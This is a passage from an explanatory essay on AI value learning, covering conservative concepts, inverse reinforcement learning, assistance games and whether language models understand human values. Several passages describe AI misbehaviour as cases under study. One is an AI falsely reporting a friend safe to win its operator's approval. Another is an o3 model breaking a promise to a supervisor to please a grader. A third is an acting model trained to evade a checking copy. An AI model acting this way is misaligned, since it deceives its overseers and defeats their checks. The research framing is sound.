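"Odd" is the simplest rule, but it also includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are nothing like the examples. A bare list of the examples includes nothing new. Taylor and colleagues point out that an AI that learned "screwdriver" as a bare list of 10,000 scans might report that it could not make one, because it could not copy any of the scanned screwdrivers exactly. A conservative concept lies somewhere between the simple rule and the bare list, but it is hard to say where. Emma Borhanian, commenting on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, doubted that the bare list is more complex than "prime from 3 to 19", since "prime" needs a definition too.

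In the burrito problem, the practical version of this, an AI sees five burritos and five other objects, then has to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, the rule will exclude poison only if one of the negative examples was a poisoned burrito. Even then, it might learn to avoid botulinum toxin but not ricin, or both but not radioactive iodine. The hope is that a conservative AI would stay close to its five positive examples, which happen to contain no poison, so that nobody has to list every poison in advance.

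Arbital extends the idea from goals to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, because people usually do it that way, and would not build molecular machinery. If an unusual step had real advantages, the AI could flag it and ask the user first. These measures alone don't make the AI safe. Given the goal of making people smile, a conservative AI would want smiles on real human heads, but it might produce them by giving people heroin, an existing drug with a well-established effect.

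### When a narrow concept comes with a guarantee

Conservatism provably works in a simple case from learning theory. Suppose a strawberry is good if its weight lies between two limits that the AI does not know. The AI weighs some good strawberries and accepts only weights within the smallest interval that contains all those measurements. The true interval must contain this one, so every weight the AI accepts is good, including any that an optimiser picks. An ordinary accuracy guarantee is much weaker, because a classifier that is right about 99% of random objects may be wrong about the object that a search selects.

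The cost is that the AI rejects some good strawberries near the limits. Take the stretch at each end of the true interval that contains a share ε/2 of the good strawberries. The chance that m random examples all miss a given stretch is (1 − ε/2)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm/2), so the chance that they miss at least one of the two is at most 2e^(−εm/2). To keep the share of missed cases below ε with probability 1 − δ, the AI therefore needs about

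m = (2/ε) ln(2/δ)

examples. If ε and δ are both 0.05, that is 148.

The guarantee fails for poisoned strawberries if the AI records only weight. A poisoned strawberry of ordinary weight falls inside the interval, and no interval of weights could exclude it without excluding good strawberries too. If the AI also measures toxins, the tightest box around the examples limits each toxin to the trace levels found in them, which excludes poisoned strawberries even though none were among the examples. The designers therefore don't need to supply an example of every poison, but they do need to ensure that the AI's description of a strawberry would register each one. Adding features to the description increases the number of examples needed. A box with 100 features has 200 sides instead of two, and the same calculation gives about 33,000 examples.

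The true concept must also have the shape the learner assumes. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania use the example of teaching aliens what a "medium build" is from labelled examples. According to the slides, fitting the tightest rectangle exploits the assumption that the true concept is a rectangle. If the features are height and weight, a man as tall as the tallest example and as light as the lightest falls inside the rectangle, even though he is thin. An optimiser that benefits from unusual combinations of features will search such corners of the rectangle.

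*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) extends this theory to people who respond to a classifier. For example, a lender publishes a rule, and rejected applicants change their finances until the rule accepts them. The model uses the worst case, in which any applicant who can reach a position that the rule wrongly accepts goes there. Such an applicant is a reasonable stand-in for an AI that searches for whatever its concept accepts. For types of concept that are closed under intersection, such as intervals and boxes, choosing the smallest concept that fits the examples works however people can move.

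A narrower concept can fail if the true concept has a hole. In one example, the good cases are all the numbers from 1/4 to 3/4 except a single number b. No finite sample reveals b, but everyone who starts outside the interval may end up at b, and no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below 1/4.

*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which a learner limited to a fixed class of concepts can succeed for every possible pattern of movement. The class must not be too rich, in a standard technical sense. Also, for any set of examples that includes a negative one, there must be a least concept that fits, meaning one that accepts only cases that every other fitting concept also accepts.

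They also show that a learner free to use any rule can do well by accepting only the positive examples it has seen, if people can move far enough to reach one and the examples are dense enough. The list of 3, 5, 13 and 19 is therefore a good rule for someone who can become one of those cases, but it doesn't help the burrito maker, who has to produce a sixth burrito that differs from the first five.

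Both papers' main guarantees assume correct labels. Sharma and Sun also handle mistaken labels, but only for straight-line boundaries and under assumptions about the data. The changes must also be real. If applicants can only pretend to have changed, no algorithm works for every possible pattern of pretence, unless the concept is trivial. A plastic strawberry is this kind of pretence, because it has the measured features of a strawberry without being one.

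### Objections to conservative concepts

In the comments under Arbital's page, readers asked whether a conservative concept was anything more than a simple classifier with a heavy penalty on false positives. One suggested making each false positive count 100 times as much as a false negative. Yudkowsky replied that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about, so the AI has to stay very close to its positive examples.

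The number example supports him, because "odd" and "prime from 3 to 19" both make no mistakes on the seven labelled numbers. Multiplying the penalty by 100 leaves both at zero, so the preference for simplicity still selects "odd". A penalty can help when the training data contains near misses. In tests on four datasets, Attias and colleagues found that stricter penalties usually reduced error more once people could improve. But a penalty cannot exclude a poison that is absent from the training data.

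Yudkowsky worried that a powerful optimiser held back by conservatism will in effect search for loopholes in the definition of "conservative", and that even a narrow concept may contain a few dangerous cases. He considered having the AI treat a case as suspicious if it was the only conservative one with some special property that the search was looking for. But every planned event is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it. Taylor and colleagues were not sure that "conservative concept" names a single natural category.

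Christiano preferred to do without the category. In his comments on Yudkowsky's list, he proposed that the AI keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make whatever is most likely to be a burrito, rather than whatever is most burrito-like. Suppose an AI gives the four number rules, from broadest to narrowest, probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. Then 21 has a 60% chance of falling under the concept, 9 has an 85% chance and 7 has a 95% chance. If the AI needed a new number, it would choose 7, 11 or 17, as a conservative AI might, but without a special rule. Christiano acknowledged that this depends on a good distribution. If every meaning the AI considers allows poison, the most probable burrito may be poisoned.

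Christiano (2016) also separated two things that people might want from conservatism. They might want the AI to extend the concept of a burrito to new cases as they intended, and he felt hopeless about that. Or they might define a burrito as whatever a judging process they can run would accept, given enough time, and want only that the AI makes no mistakes about the verdict. In that case he saw little need for research on conservative concepts, because if "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, an AI rewarded by the judge will learn it anyway.

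Yudkowsky thought that generalising cautiously from sample burritos was much simpler than building an ideal judge. He asked whether Christiano was imagining a tamper-proof machine that could detect poisons unknown to its builders. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. If it checked 1% of burritos, it could spend 50 times as much effort on each one as the maker did and increase the total effort by only half. He conceded that just asking the judge would not be enough, and called this the biggest open problem for his approach.

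The checklist experiment by Yang and colleagues came close to this arrangement. Their stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge and graded answers only occasionally. It caught a decline that the cheaper judge missed, which is mildly encouraging for Christiano. But its scores were never used in training, so the model was under no pressure to exploit the stronger judge's mistakes. The experiment was therefore an easier test than one in which that judge also supplied the reward.

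## Would inferring goals from behaviour, or stating them in words, solve the problem?

A label doesn't record why the person gave it. If User2 slips on a banana peel and presses the button that labels a scarf as a strawberry, an AI that learns from labels counts the scarf as a positive instance. The AI could instead treat the button press as an action and infer which combination of aim and mistakes would have led User2 to press. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the study of inferences like this.

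Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high total from a given reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour. The inferred reward is often a much shorter description of the task than the behaviour is, so it may carry over better to new situations. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have used rewards inferred from expert demonstrations to guide self-driving cars in places the cars had not seen before.

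To get round the button problem, IRL would have to separate what User2 wants from how she goes wrong, so that the AI aims only at the first. The two parts together predict every button press, but the presses alone don't determine where one part ends and the other begins.

### One choice, many rewards

Suppose a person never makes mistakes and always takes a real strawberry over a plastic one. A reward of 1 for the real strawberry and 0 for the plastic one fits this behaviour, but so do rewards of 10 and 9, or 0 for both. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that an all-zero reward makes every choice equally good. No choice would then be a mistake, so this reward fits any behaviour.

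Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this degeneracy a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That excludes the all-zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb, since the person might only slightly prefer what they did to the alternatives.

Much later work assumes that people choose noisily, and take better options more often:

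P(real) = e^R(real) / (e^R(real) + e^R(plastic))

If she takes the real strawberry 99 times out of 100, the two rewards must differ by ln 99, or about 4.6. The all-zero reward no longer fits, because it predicts an even split. But rewards of 4.6 and 0 fit exactly as well as 0 and −4.6. The choice between these pairs matters once the AI has a third option, such as bringing Sally nothing, with a reward of 0. The first pair makes bringing her a real strawberry better than bringing nothing, while the second makes the two equally good. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that choices reveal only differences between the values of actions, and that recovering preferences and beliefs takes further assumptions.

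Sequences of actions leave more room. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem about noisy choosers in a known environment. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish a reward r from

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s is the situation, a the action, s′ the next situation, β the weight on later rewards and Φ any bounded function of the situation. Let Φ be 5 while she holds a strawberry and 0 otherwise, with β close to 1. The new reward pays her about 5 for picking a strawberry up and charges her about 5 for putting it down. Her behaviour stays the same, so no amount of further watching would reveal which reward is hers.

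This does no harm while the AI works in the same conditions as the person. But suppose it moves to a kitchen where somebody keeps taking the strawberry out of its gripper. If it still uses the scores it learned in the old kitchen, it gets 5 points for each pickup and never incurs the penalty for putting the strawberry down, so it has a reason to keep picking up strawberries all day.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to more general environments and makes explicit that rewards can also differ freely in situations that have no chance of arising in the demonstrations. If a poisoned strawberry never comes within the person's reach, her behaviour gives no evidence about how bad it would be to take one.

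Observing the same person in several environments helps a good deal. If she chooses noisily and the environments differ enough, an observer can recover her reward up to a constant. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also describes a 2022 proof that an inferred reward can work in a new environment even if the observer has not fully identified it, provided the observed environments are suitably varied.

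### Wants and mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call whatever turns a reward into behaviour a planner, and it includes all of a person's biases and errors. Even an observer who can predict everything the person will do still has to divide that behaviour into a reward and a planner. The strawberry choice allows at least three divisions:

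| Reward for real strawberry | Reward for plastic strawberry | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the highest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Takes the real one out of habit, whatever the rewards |
| 0 | 1 | Takes whatever has the lowest reward |

An AI that accepted the last row would bring Sally plastic strawberries as a favour. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. So whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the evidence.

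The first row looks obviously right only because the example contains no mistakes. If the person sometimes picks up the plastic strawberry in dim light, the planner in the first row can match her behaviour only with a reward that favours plastic strawberries in dim light. The sensible explanation is that she couldn't see properly, but the data fit both explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not settle this, although it does settle the case of the strawberry and the button when User2's labels contain no errors. Running a planner on a reward produces the person's behaviour, so no pair of planner and reward can be much simpler than the shortest description of that behaviour. The "habit" pair is that description plus a reward of zero, so it is close to the minimum. The sensible pair also has to contain the information about which actions were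 mistakes, so they expect it to be longer. Reversing the signs of both reward and planner adds only a few bits and yields the opposite goal with the same predictions. They concede that the argument depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language that makes the sensible pair shortest, and nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs what they call normative assumptions, which it cannot get from behaviour alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone has acted irrationally.

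For strawberries, these assumptions could probably be modest. The assumption "in good light, User2 usually takes the thing she wants" would exclude the second and third rows, and hardly anyone would dispute it. It is less useful where User2 can't judge the object herself, as with an unfamiliar poison.

Her planner may also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning from imperfect people assume those people's way of acting stays fixed, and it studies people who are still learning. If User2 gets better at spotting fakes during training, her early button presses deserve less weight than her later ones.

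*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a problem that would remain even with a perfect account of the operator's mistakes. Suppose an operator wants an AI to take a friend into hiding. The AI could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that the friend is safe, and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. If she trusts the report, she may prefer what she observes to what she would have observed had the AI hidden the friend, though the facts would horrify her. An AI that infers her preferences about observations therefore ends up with a sensory goal again.

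### An AI that stays uncertain

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, the person and the AI share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The AI starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these probabilities as the person acts. This gives the AI a reason to ask questions and the person a reason to teach, for instance by holding a real strawberry next to a plastic one.

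Suppose the AI assigns a 70% chance to Sally wanting a strawberry to eat and a 30% chance to her wanting an ornament. The right object is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. The expected value is 0.7 for acting at once and 0.9 for asking first, so the AI asks. If the first chance were 95%, it would act without asking.

This approach depends mainly on two assumptions. The AI has to know how the person's actions relate to her wants, which is the planner problem again, and the true reward has to be among the possibilities it considers. MIRI's objection to assistance games is partly about the second assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such an AI has a reason to ask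 which colour people prefer, but no reason to ask whether they want paperclips. It also stops asking, and so stops deferring, once no answer could change its plan enough to make asking worthwhile, even if the plan is bad.

### A rule nobody has written down

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, claimed that nobody knew a simple rule for turning observations of people into their true values, or even into a good target for a Task AGI. His test case was a demanding version of the strawberry task, in which the AI must develop molecular nanotechnology, use it to make one strawberry, and then stop, with as few side effects as possible. He saw no strong reason to think the rule must be complicated, but said nobody had proposed even satisfactory pseudocode for it.

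In his example of what goes wrong, the AI's utility is U₁ if a future signal from its operators is 1, and U₂ if the signal is 2. If U₁ is easier to achieve, the AI has a reason to make the signal 1. People also make mistakes, especially about complicated questions, and a plan may go wrong without anyone noticing until it is too late to press a button.

Having the AI learn the rule would not obviously help. Unless the learned rule were compact and readable, the AI's designers could not be confident that good behaviour in development would continue afterwards. For example, the rule "Something good happened if the humans smiled" would pass many small tests. Yudkowsky allows one exception, in which the designers wait until the AI has an advanced model of the world, inspect that model, and point by hand to the part that seems to represent what they want.

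Christiano proposed instead that the AI learn which steps the user would approve of, which doesn't require a rule for extracting a goal. In his comments on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, he wanted to first turn almost all of them into ordinary learning problems, and then ask which parts would be especially hard to learn. Yudkowsky expected some problems to be too hard to leave to learning, so he wanted people to solve those directly.

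Approval has a practical advantage over an inferred goal, because the user can object to a step before the AI has finished the plan. If the AI proposes to mould a strawberry out of plastic, User2 can refuse without having to define a strawberry. But she may mistake a harmful step for a harmless one, and an AI that selects steps for her approval will tend to find those that look better than they are. Christiano (2016) accepted that building a good enough judge would mean solving several big research problems.

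The same disagreement appears under Arbital's page on ambiguous inductions. Christiano commented there that the hard part is motivation, not inductive ability. His first instinct was to build systems that respect people's preferences about how those systems compute, including when they should ask for clarification. Another reader responded to the objection that an AI cannot rely on a concept of "user" that it has yet to learn. The reader said that easier inferences could guide harder ones, provided that the designers thought carefully about how far to trust the earliest ones.

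### What language models changed

Language models largely remove that objection. They learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains them to carry out tasks, so they already have concepts of users, strawberries and mistakes when that training begins. This still leaves open what a model will be motivated to do.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, showed value identification to be easier than MIRI had suggested. His point was about having a function that people can consult to tell good outcomes from bad. He thought MIRI had treated getting one as a hard problem in its own right. A model might understand what people value and still lie about it or stay silent, but GPT-4 would say which outcomes were good or bad almost as reliably as an average person. Many readers misunderstood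 Barnett, which he later blamed on his own careless wording. He did not claim that MIRI had expected advanced AIs to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cared about human values.

Barnett also summarises the reply of Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger, though he admits that his summary is a rough caricature. In his summary, they reply that the argument was always about getting an AI to care about human values, and that GPT-4's understanding of those values is no evidence that it cares about them. Barnett quotes Soares as recalling that people expected an AI to read Wikipedia and work out what it needed to know about value, but that "the hard bit is in making it care".

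Soares's own 2015 paper partly supports each side. In it, he warns that a system clever enough to understand human intentions would not necessarily pursue them, just as people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't give up contraception. But he also writes that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person is "no easy task", which is the difficulty Barnett had in mind. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach this level of language ability so early.

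Barnett's case is stronger for a simple goal concept like "strawberry" than for human values as a whole. If you ask a current model whether a plastic strawberry would satisfy Sally, it will answer no and explain why. That makes it a usable classifier, and nobody had to write the rule by hand. However, it classifies descriptions, so it will give a confident wrong answer if the description is based on a misleading camera image. A sensible answer to an ordinary question also doesn't show that the classifier would remain accurate on the results of a powerful search for things it accepts.

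Models also act on what people mean, at least in ordinary use. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Barnett predicted in 2023 that near-future AIs would not fail dramatically at a task like filling a cauldron. A year later, he wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, without taking them to a literal extreme. He was relying on everyday experience, which is better evidence about common requests than about long tasks in which the AI has many ways to succeed.

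The experiments by Højmark and colleagues on OpenAI's o3 show how a model can understand what its developers want and still not act on it. The late-stage copy that broke its promise to a supervisor 87% of the time had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. But it had also learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and it usually acted on that instead.

This is roughly what we would expect from Soares's warning, since information about what the developers wanted did not determine what the model did. But the researchers planted both beliefs to create a conflict, and they tested o3 before any safety training, so the result does not show how often a finished product would do the same.

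The finding does not refute Barnett, who claimed only that people could get good judgements out of a model. It even suggests that developers could use a separate copy of the model to check each proposed step, and block any step it classifies as harmful. This would be a crude version of Christiano's approval scheme, and would probably have stopped some of the attacks in the replays. It would be less reliable if developers also trained the acting model to get past the check, because the training would then reward harmful steps that the copy misclassified as harmless.
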